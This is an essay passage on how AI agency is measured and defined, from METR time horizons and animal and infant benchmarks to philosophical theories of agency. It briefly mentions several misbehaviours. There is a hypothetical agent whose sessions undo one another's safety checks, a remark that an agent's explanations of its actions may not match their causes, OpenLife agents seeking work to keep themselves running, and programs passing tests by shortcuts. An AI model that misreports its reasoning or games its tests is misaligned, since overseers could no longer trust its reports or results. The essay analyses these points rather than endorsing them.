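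Equal steps on this scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks also differ from most work. They are self-contained, they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually score the result. The people who set the times were new to each problem, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with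 internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office, though it doesn't count against METR's direct measurements on its own tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

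Jaeger could fairly cite this result as support, since designing a useful test is closer to his large world than repairing code is. But the gap may instead exist because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show. If so, the gap should narrow as developers find better ways to score such work, whereas if Jaeger is right, it should persist however they train their models.

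The time horizon measures ability in units of human labour, so it uses people as the benchmark. *E. coli* and the thermostat have no time horizon because neither can attempt any of the tasks. The measure also leaves out how much an agent decides for itself. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent's autonomy by the changing set of factors that restrict what is up to the agent. For the software agent, these would include the user's request, the commands that the harness allows and any notes from earlier jobs. METR fixes the goal and the tools in advance, so a model can complete longer tasks without gaining any control over which tasks it does.

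### Whether the goals hold together

A system might pursue each of its goals well and still be self-defeating. For example, a house might have heating set to keep the temperature from falling below 22° and air conditioning set to keep it from rising above 20°. Both devices could work perfectly and still counteract each other all day.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agency involves some protection against an agent's goals undermining one another. He gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep her friends' respect. She has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, because if she gorges herself one minute and tries to look restrained the next, she will achieve neither.

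Shea mainly criticises accounts that look for representations of goals inside a system. A researcher might find that a network represents a goal, a map and a plan, yet overlook whether its goals work together. Purely behavioural accounts already require some coherence, because we can't predict a system by its goals if it keeps working against them. In Orseau and colleagues' test, for example, the triangle can switch from one balloon to another, but each switch makes the agent description less probable, so a triangle that switched at every step would stop looking like an agent.

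Shea thinks coherence comes in degrees, and people are often incoherent. He expects a system to need more coherence as it gets better at pursuing goals, because its actions can then undo one another in more ways. A thermostat has only one goal, so it needs no protection against this. *E. coli* combines signals about food with signals about its own energy, but they all act on the same few flagella, so the cell either swims on or tumbles.

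The software agent also needs to pursue its goals consistently from one job to the next. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key are a small failure of this kind, and longer work allows larger ones. One session might add checks to the shop's tax-calculation code to make it safer, and the next might delete them to make it faster. Both changes could pass their tests, and the agent could have a time horizon of a week, even though its sessions kept undoing each other's work. Behavioural tests miss this if they score each job separately. An engineer could look for it by giving an agent two lasting goals that compete, such as correct tax and low running costs, and checking over many jobs whether it trades one against the other at a steady rate.

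## What tests built for animals and children show about machines

Crows can't attempt METR's programming tasks, so a time horizon can't show how a machine compares with a crow. Using biology as a benchmark requires problems that an animal, a child and a program can all attempt, preferably without language. Comparative cognition, the field that studies the minds of different species, has many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, its researchers look for the mechanisms behind animal behaviour and have found, for example, that kea, large parrots from New Zealand, solve problems by statistical inference. Researchers in this field have long had to deal with subjects that get the right answer for the wrong reason and can't explain how they reached it.

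### How a hidden-object test works

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. To test for it, an experimenter lets the subject watch food disappear behind one of two screens and then search for it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) mentions versions for infants, several primate species and four parrot species.

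A subject that goes to the correct screen may not know that the food is there. It might prefer the left, or smell the food, or go wherever it last saw something move. The experimenter needs a control for each possibility. If she uses both sides equally often, a subject that always goes left finds the food only half the time. After hiding the food, she can move a worthless object behind the other screen, so that a subject that follows the latest movement chooses the wrong screen.

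A detour test works in a similar way. The reward sits behind a transparent wall, so the subject has to move away from the reward before it can reach it. A subject that heads straight for the reward will bump into the wall.

Controls exclude only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used 30 artificial agents with known abilities to test a method for inferring abilities from scores. Some were "fraudsters", which behaved as if they had object permanence but didn't. Others had it but could still fail because of some other weakness. Psychologists describe such mismatches as a gap between performance (what a subject does in a test) and competence (the ability the test is supposed to measure).

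### The Animal-AI Olympics

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) brought such tests to AI through a simulated arena with realistic physics. Green and yellow balls stand for food, touching a red ball or red floor ends the attempt in failure, and the score falls over time. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks to push. In the competition that followed, developers could train their programs with all of these objects but never saw the tests. The competition had 300 tasks, each in three versions, arranged in ten levels from reaching food to using tools. More than 60 teams entered, mostly with programs trained by reinforcement learning.

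In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues then gave 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 of the programs. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs earned 34%.

The gap between children and programs depended heavily on the kind of task. They did about equally well at reaching food and at choosing the better of two visible rewards. On the level with obstacles to go around, a randomly chosen program would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time. The gap was almost as large on tasks with hidden objects. Both groups did badly with tools, although at least six children solved every task.

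The controls suggest that some programs relied on shortcuts. When the experimenters changed the colour of the walls and floor in a simple food-finding task, the programs' scores fell sharply, even though the colour had nothing to do with the food. The competition's winner, Trrrrr, passed one maze with a fence but failed another in which the program and the reward had swapped places.

The children's scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Age made little difference, but children who often played joystick games tended to form a separate group with higher scores, so the test partly measured gaming experience. The age results may be unreliable, because the published mean, median and spread for six-year-olds are identical to those for eight-year-olds, which looks like a copying error.

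### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on the same 40 tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 12 attempts per level. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short scripts, such as instructions to turn 45 degrees or go forward ten steps.

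The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels and only occasional ones on the harder levels. The children did better on every level, and the models never beat the ten best competition entrants. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

These models were not trained for the arena, so the test was a fair check of what they could do unprepared. But the controls put them at a disadvantage. A model saw one picture after each script, so if it turned 180 degrees it could miss a reward halfway round. It often lined up almost correctly and then walked just past the ball. It had at most 30 scripts per task and started each task with no memory of the others. The children could learn as they went, and they had twice the time given to the competition programs.

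Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest finer controls or some training in steering. Researchers could also make the children type the scripts and look at one picture at a time, as the models had to. If the children also missed the ball, the original gap would have come more from steering than from physical common sense. The scores are for models from mid-2024 and don't show what a model can do at the end of 2026.

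### Newer yardsticks, from mice to schoolchildren

Several tests from 2026 extend the approach. *CheeseBench* (2026) takes its tasks from published experiments on rodents. A language model gets no explanation of the task and has to learn from a numerical reward, as a mouse learns from food. The animal scores are approximate figures from earlier publications. A real mouse also uses smell and gets tired and hungry, so a model with the same score may have faced a rather different problem.

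Researchers can give every test to the same children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mental rotation (recognizing a rotated shape). The models did well on language and mathematics, but even the best commercial ones struggled with visual patterns, and every model scored close to chance on mental rotation.

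Psychologists often score children with a formula like this one:

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the child's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child two units above it has an 88% chance. The formula places children and questions on the same scale, so it works only if questions that are hard for one child are generally hard for the others.

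Tan and colleagues checked whether models follow the same order. Across whole tasks they partly did, and larger models agreed with the children more, though less than two halves of the group of children agreed with each other. Within a task, the agreement was slight. The children were relatively better at addition and the models at fractions. On some tasks, including mathematics, the smallest models made mistakes like those of the least able children, who were often the youngest. This resemblance did not appear for vocabulary or visual patterns, so a model doesn't have a single mental age across subjects.

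*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of reasoning tests, goes further and reports findings that difficulty for people doesn't correlate with difficulty for AI systems. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't hold as a general rule. However, they limited the length of the models' answers, which may have cut short models that reason at length.

*CogGym* (2026) converts experiments from more than 30 laboratories into a common format and measures how closely models reproduce people's responses, including their uncertainty and disagreements. A model that answered everything correctly would score poorly wherever people make mistakes. The test is useful to psychologists who want a model of the human mind, but a low score doesn't imply that a machine is less able than a person.

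### What infants expect of agents

Infants can also serve as a benchmark for recognizing agency in others. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy, as if they had expected the person to want the same thing as before. They showed no such expectation when an inanimate object replaced the hand.

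*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of experiment into a test for machines. A program watches eight short scenes in which a simple figure pursues a goal, then judges whether a ninth is plausible. Some scenes test whether it expects the figure to take an efficient route, and others whether it allows for two figures having different goals. The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not reason as infants do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presented a program that succeeded, but its builders had supplied it with a model of how agents choose actions, so it did not have to acquire an infant's expectations itself.

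*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) includes a test of much more recent models. In each video, a girl or a dog moves toward one of two objects, or a pendulum pushes a ball toward one. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks the more likely continuation. The correct answer is that the girl or dog will go toward the same object as before, while the ball will go toward the same place. Two hundred adults watched one video each.

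The last column below shows the share of answers that picked the same object when the actor was alive, minus the share that did so when it wasn't. A viewer who ignored whether the actor was alive would score about zero.

| | Living actor, % correct | Inanimate actor, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
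| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

The combined figure shows that Claude Opus 4.6 treated living actors differently from balls, although its 37% for living actors alone looks like a complete failure to understand goals. It usually predicted that things would return to the same place, but much less often for girls and dogs than for balls. GPT-5.2 tended to predict a return to the same object. Four models made no reliable distinction, and one did better than the adults on both kinds of video.

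Treger and Ullman find it striking that infants of six to nine months reach about 75% in a similar task after seeing so little of the world. This is a fair point about how efficiently infants learn, but it is weaker evidence for comparing their ability with that of the models, because Woodward timed how long infants looked, while the models chose between pictures.

In a separate experiment, Treger and Ullman trained two similar networks, both built from existing image and language models, to predict where an actor would go. One also received a label saying whether each actor was living. After 320 examples and 100 rounds of training, the network with labels was always right, while the other was right only about 80% of the time after 1,000 rounds. This result alone isn't surprising, because the answer depended on what the label supplied. But when both networks could see whether an actor moved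 by itself, the one that first learned to classify actors still did better with far less data. Infants may therefore be a good source of ideas about what to teach a machine first, whatever their value as a benchmark.

### Moravec's paradox and the case of agency

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so animals do them without effort and people underestimate how hard they are.

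The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues that agency is the hardest case. An animal has to pursue several competing goals over long periods, and nobody knows how its neural circuits combine to produce that behavior. Neuroscientists may think they understand agency because they can trace the circuits for fighting or mating. The essay compares this with the history of vision research. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and other cells that combine their signals. Engineers then spent decades building separate solutions for edges, shading and motion, but together these never produced a machine that could see.

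The comparison also gives a reason to doubt the biology-first claim. Engineers eventually built machines that recognize objects, and the essay acknowledges that people still debate how much this taught anyone about vision. If engineers could build machine vision without understanding vision, they may be able to build machine agency without understanding agency.

Several of the essay's specific claims about what AI can't yet do have held up unevenly. It says we can't trust an agent based on a language model to navigate the US National Institutes of Health website and submit a grant proposal. By the end of 2026, agents routinely browse the web and finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, so the length of the job is no longer a good reason for doubt. But an agent that is able to do a task may still be too unreliable to trust with it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of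 the time and never corrects itself would complete a 20-step form about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An agent might also fail for reasons unrelated to agency, such as the phone verification that kept the OpenLife agents off many websites.

The essay also says it is far from certain that language models could carry out a whole cycle of research, from reading the literature to running an experiment and revising the hypothesis. They have improved a lot at mathematics. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community certified it. Language models seem to be worse at deciding what to investigate. They designed tests of AI systems for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. In a physical laboratory, the models would also have to deal with broken equipment and spoiled samples.

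The essay's other example is cleaning a house. In *π0.5* (2025), the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data, though they still made mistakes. So the basic skill existed by spring 2025, but the essay's standard is higher because it begins with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. A comparable robot would have to keep an unfamiliar house clean for weeks, decide for itself what needed doing, and cope when someone moved the furniture or the vacuum bag filled up.

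Finally, the essay says that we can't combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust behaviour. A language model in its harness is only a partial counterexample, because the model learned to perceive and plan through training; engineers didn't assemble those abilities from parts. The essay looks strongest on competing goals over long periods. The OpenLife agents, for example, were poor at finding work that would keep them running.

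### Tests that people find easy

Researchers now use Moravec's paradox to design benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* is the latest in a series that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Earlier versions used static puzzles, while the new one puts the player in small, unfamiliar interactive worlds. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. The scoring compares how many actions people and machines need.

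When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) came out in March, people reliably solved its worlds, while AI systems struggled to do so consistently without a lot of extra scaffolding, also called a harness. Whether this help is cheating depends on whether one counts the scaffolding as part of the agent, and a tester could reasonably report scores with and without it. The test is closer than most to Jaeger's ill-defined problems, because nobody tells the player what counts as success.

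In January 2026 the gap was just as wide for simple vision. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need very little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical pictures. Adults answered 94.1% correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On questions about which points a tangled line connects, it got 13% right, compared with about 90% for adults.

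The models may have struggled partly because they had to answer in words. People solve a maze by tracing the route, and Chen and colleagues made a second version in which image and video generators could draw their answers. The generators showed promising gains in following lines but remained unreliable. This is another example of the performance gap, since a system may be able to trace a path that it can't describe.

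By late 2026 the best models rarely failed everyday questions of this kind on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* on November 24, 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered questions, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The questions differ from those in *BabyVision*, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't measure progress directly. But Moravec's paradox now seems to be more about how reliably machines see than about whether they can see at all.

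Benchmarks built in this way exaggerate the difference between people and machines. Suppose a person and a model each get 500 out of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, but mostly different ones. They are equally good overall, but if a tester keeps only the 500 questions that the model got wrong, the model scores zero and the person does very well. Such a collection is excellent for finding out what to fix, but it can't show how far machines are behind people in general, just as a collection of long multiplications couldn't show how far people are behind machines.

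### Unfair in both directions

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of exaggerating what people can do when comparing them with another species. Voudouris and colleagues took up his warning in their study of the children. Children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook to fetch something until they are 8 to 10, though the task seems trivial. Adults sometimes avoid a trap even when it sits above the tube, where nothing could fall into it. In a milder case, the tasks in *BabyVision* are meant for young children, yet adults found the two identical pictures only 80% of the time. Comparisons with people therefore need people's actual scores, obtained under the same conditions.

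In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two mistakes that lead people to underestimate machines. One is to treat a failure as a lack of ability when an incidental obstacle caused it, such as the clumsy steering in the Animal-AI arena. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that multiplied by an unfamiliar procedure would still be able to multiply, provided the procedure also worked for new numbers.

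Success on a test can also mislead. A program that finds food only when the walls are the usual colour has a method that doesn't generalize, so it is fair to call it a shortcut. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both overstating and understating how similar AI systems are to people and animals. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work for an AI company, make a similar point in *Machine Psychometrics* and want a profile of many traits instead of a single score.

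A fair tester would scrutinize successes and failures equally. After a success, she would change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the subject still succeeds. After a failure, she would remove demands unrelated to the ability being tested, such as typing commands or describing a path in words. Comparative psychologists already do both with animals. Machines are easier to test because a tester can reset a program and run it a thousand times, but harder because its training data may describe the test.

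### Whether one scale fits machines

Placing machines on a single scale of minds, from bacteria to humans, hides how uneven their abilities can be. Pezzulo and Levin's cognitive light cone lends itself to such a scale to some degree, since it ranks agents by the size of their goals. The two best Animal-AI programs, Trrrrr and ironbar, had almost the same overall score, better than about 22% of the children. But ironbar beat 97% of the children at simply reaching food and only 1% when the colours changed, while Trrrrr did no better than the weakest children with hidden objects.

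*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, 2026) replaces the line with maps. One map places machines and systems with nervous systems on three axes, which are how much they compute, interact with others, and have agency. Animals are spread widely along the agency axis, whereas artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency, with a large gap beside them. The positions are only relative, so the width of the gap has no precise meaning. Solé and colleagues attribute such gaps to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of current design, and suggest that hybrids of living and artificial parts might fill some of them.

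The agency gap follows largely from their definition, in which agency is a system's capacity to maintain itself through its dealings with its environment. They express it as

J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt]

A = |∂J/∂π|

V, the system's viability, measures how far it is from breaking down, and π is its policy, or way of choosing actions. J is the total viability expected over a period T, and agency, A, is how much J changes when the policy changes. To simplify, let V be 1 while the system is intact and 0 afterwards, and let T be ten hours. If *E. coli* in patchy water lasts nine hours when it steers well and four when it tumbles at random, A is five hours. The network file behind the software agent lasts all ten hours whether or not the agent fixes the shop's tax calculation, so A is zero.

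By the same calculation, a bacterium in rich broth and a patient whom nurses keep alive have almost no agency either, because they survive whatever they do. The formula measures how much is at stake for a system at a given moment. Most organisms differ from most machines in this respect, but the difference doesn't predict how well either will perform a task.

A single scale works fairly well for animals because evolution built later abilities on top of earlier ones, so success at a difficult task is good evidence that an animal can also do simpler ones. Comparative psychologists don't test whether an animal can walk up to food, since an animal that couldn't would not survive. Yet Voudouris and colleagues had to exclude 24 of the 54 programs they considered for their study because those programs failed at least two of the four food-finding tasks. Language models learned fractions and tax law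 from human writing, without first having to find food or keep track of a hidden object. A shop owner who wants the software agent to run a robot in her stockroom therefore can't infer from its repairs to the tax code that it will look behind the shelf where it last saw a parcel, and would have to test this with a hidden parcel.

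## Which field should set the standard for agency

A shop owner could hide a parcel to test whether her robot looks behind shelves, but whether the robot is an agent also depends on whose definition she uses. Biologists start their definitions from the cell, cognitive scientists mostly from people, and AI researchers from the systems they build.

### Human cognition as the standard

Cognitive science has an obvious advantage over biology in setting the standard for agency, because it studies the abilities that people want from a software agent, such as reasoning and language, which a bacterium lacks. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the open-ended thinking that is so hard to explain or reproduce: a person can play chess, work out why her opponent left the room angry, and later use the scene in a novel.

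"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues that AI should serve psychology again, as it did in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers wrote programs partly to test theories of how people think. The paper accepts that cognition may be a form of computation, so it doesn't share biologists' objection to treating living things as machines, but it denies that engineers can therefore build a mind. It also rejects "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. It predicts that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be decoys at best, and that psychologists who use them as models of human thought will understand it less well.

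Van Rooij and colleagues support this with a proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, and ε(n) is a small margin. If a person might show any of 2 out of 10 possible behaviours, a program that chose at random would look human 20% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Her method may even fail on most attempts.

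The paper's "Ingenia theorem" is that no method can do this in a practical amount of time as situations become more complex. "Practical" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proof relies on a puzzle that was already known to be intractable from work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. The solver gets a supply of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which. The argument then runs:

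1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it the puzzle's inputs as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, the perfect program exists. Otherwise it doesn't.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

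Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, places the error in what amounts to step 2. The puzzle's data can follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently, but Ingenia's method only has to work on records of human behaviour, which are much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, mostly follows the rules of chess. The method could therefore succeed on such records and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy adds that, by the same proof, it would be intractable to learn to recognize the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, yet neural networks have long been able to do this.

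Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved AI can't learn to be human-like, though he doesn't claim that it can. A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out any procedure, including ones whose results nobody could predict from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. But a machine's inability to guess a secret key isn't an interesting failure. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and may mostly follow known procedures, often writing the steps on paper, where a learner could also see them.

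This reply defeats the proof as it stands. Even a sound version would describe how the difficulty grows with complexity but not at what point it becomes too great, so it couldn't show that any particular system is a decoy. It would also concern behaving like a person, whereas the software agent can repair the shop's tax calculation in a way that no human programmer would think of.

### A score based on human abilities

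Cognitive science can also supply a standard without an impossibility proof. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and vision, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard model of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

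Psychologists built that theory by finding which test results correlate in people, and the same results needn't correlate in machines. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that models were relatively better at fractions and children at addition. Adding up the ten scores can also mislead. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have to be reminded of everything each day. The total measures intelligence but not agency, because none of the ten abilities is having or choosing goals, and the tester supplies a goal with each question.

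A human standard has the opposite problem from a biological one. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly modelled agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. For example, they have trouble describing a bacterium's agency except by what it lacks.

### The case for AI research

AI researchers can test their definitions on existing systems and revise the definitions when they fail. Kenton and colleagues found a case that their procedure gets wrong, and METR updated its tasks when they became too easy for the models. Engineers also built the software agent without a theory of life, so producing its abilities doesn't require one.

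The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* also argues that simple problems can be a poor guide to complicated ones. Engineers used to build a separate system for each narrow language task. They now get better results by training one system on a huge range of material and then adapting it. In one experiment the essay cites, a network learned to make numerical predictions from a few examples. When its training covered few kinds of task, it treated every new task as one it had already seen. Once the variety passed a certain point, it could handle new tasks. A researcher who studied only the early stage would have concluded that such networks just memorize.

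Lyon and Keijzer favour starting with simple organisms such as *E. coli* because biologists have learned so much from them. But if learning at scale changes how a system works, the simplest agent may be a misleading model for one trained on millions of tasks. A critic replying to the essay defends simple experiments by pointing out that human participants have already had rich and varied lives, so even a simple test studies a complex subject. The same is true of *E. coli*, whose ancestors spent billions of years under selection.

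The essay gives mixed evidence on whether an agent needs a body. Agents that learned language in an interactive three-dimensional world applied it perfectly to new combinations of words, and did better than agents that learned from still images. But the author has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that a body or contact with the physical world improves language models on language-only tests. AI researchers can vary whether an agent has a body or physical contact with the world and measure the effect, which is hard to do with organisms.

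AI research doesn't have a single standard for agency. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) compares definitions from the 1990s, when interest in software agents was growing. Some researchers required only sensors and effectors, others required human-like mental states, and the roboticist Tim Smithers thought agency resulted from the right kind of continuing interaction with the world. Smithers also complained that loose use of "autonomy" had made it difficult to tell autonomous systems from self-regulating ones. Engineers once called web crawlers software agents too, but few would today. A definition that follows the latest products is easy to test but unlikely to settle what agency is.

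### Profiles and essences

Several philosophers refuse to choose a field. Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an agent by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is aiming for certain states in many situations and restoring them after a disturbance. At a higher level, a system works out the value of possible outcomes instead of repeating whatever paid off before.
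- **Autonomy** is starting to act without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer put in.
- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without a person carrying out or supervising each step.
- **Planning** is making decisions that depend on one another over time, based on a learned sense of what is useful for later.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons, which requires beliefs and an ability to reflect on them.

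Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension, and a system without it isn't an agent. The other dimensions can vary independently. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores highly on every other dimension. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The software agent plans far better than the bacterium but, unlike the bacterium, starts only when it receives a request, so neither has more agency overall.

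Dung starts by assuming that machines could be agents, because a theory that excluded them couldn't describe how they differ from one another. A biologist might object that this assumes the very thing in dispute, but Dung allows that research could later show that agency requires a particular origin or material. He just doesn't want the definition to decide this in advance. Some biologists want to keep machine terms out of the definition for the same reason.

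His minimal test of autonomy is too easy to pass. He says that ChatGPT acts only when prompted, whereas animals act on their own. A programmer could make the model pass by adding a timer that starts it every morning, as OpenLife does with its agents, but this would hardly make the model more like an animal.

Chai and Railton also use a profile, but they give a reason why its seven capacities belong together. An agent acts on an expectation, and the result may contradict it, so every action is also an experiment. What the agent learns makes its next action more likely to succeed. This helps explain how evolution could have produced both agency and intelligence, since the first organisms that could learn by acting would have been better at finding what they needed. Chai and Railton call the connected capacities a "functional kind", a class of things that belong together because of how they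 work.

They don't think the idea of agency requires goals to come from outside. Organisms revise their final goals as well as their plans, because fixed responses would make them less adaptable. If that is right, developers who want more adaptable machines will have a reason to give them more control over their goals.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that agency has a single essential property, the ability to model what would follow from possible actions. A driver does this when she considers what would happen if she took the bridge instead of the tunnel. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents, and would explain why planning, learning and choice tend to occur together. It fits a software agent that predicts whether a change will pass the tests before making it. It is harder to apply to *E. coli*, which shows no sign of comparing alternatives.

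An essence of this kind is most useful where abilities occur together, as they often do in animals. Machines can more easily have one ability without the others. For example, a language model can compare elaborate alternatives when asked and then do nothing for a week. Dung's profile records this difference, which Davoody Beni's criterion alone does not capture.

### Agency as something people grant

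Timaite and Castelle object to both profiles and essences. They hold that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, rather than each possessing some amount of it. Some languages mark agency in their grammar, so that the word for "boy" takes an ending in "the boy threw the rock" that it lacks in "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use such endings to study whom speakers treat as agents.

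Timaite and Castelle divide agency into flexibility and accountability, drawing on the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers how others do respond. They may praise or blame the agent, grant it a right to act, or hold it to a duty. California, for example, has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate. Flexibility and accountability can each be spread across several parties. Someone who walks into a cyclist is solely accountable, but if she hits the cyclist while behind the wheel of a self-driving car, the manufacturer may be accountable too.

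Only one of the six definitions from the 1990s that Timaite and Castelle analysed included any form of accountability. They doubt that today's systems are accountable either. A user can ask an AI agent why it did something, but its explanation may have little to do with what produced the action. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes blame by presenting its product as an agent in its own right.

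This warning is valuable even if the broader claim, that agency is only an attribution, is wrong. That claim faces an old difficulty, because people can attribute agency wrongly. Sailors have blamed storms on angry gods, but their fear didn't give the storms goals. Timaite and Castelle could reply that storms lack flexibility. However, flexibility is a property of the system, and researchers can measure some of it without asking who gets blamed. Timaite and Castelle's account works better as a theory of who counts as answerable than as a replacement for every other use of the word "agency".

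### Where the disciplines met

In May 2026 the Montreal AI consortium IVADO brought philosophers and AI researchers together to ask whether they meant the same thing by "agency". The conference report, Facal's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), records general agreement that people set the objectives of current AI systems. The speakers disagreed about how much this matters.

The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that agents in the philosophical sense pursue their own ends, while computer scientists use the word for systems that carry out goal-directed tasks with tools. Anandi Hattiangadi, also a philosopher, argued that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they aren't agents in any meaningful sense. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and proposed signs that engineers can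 observe, such as long-term planning, flexible behaviour and direct effects on the world. She thought questions of safety and governance often don't depend on consciousness.

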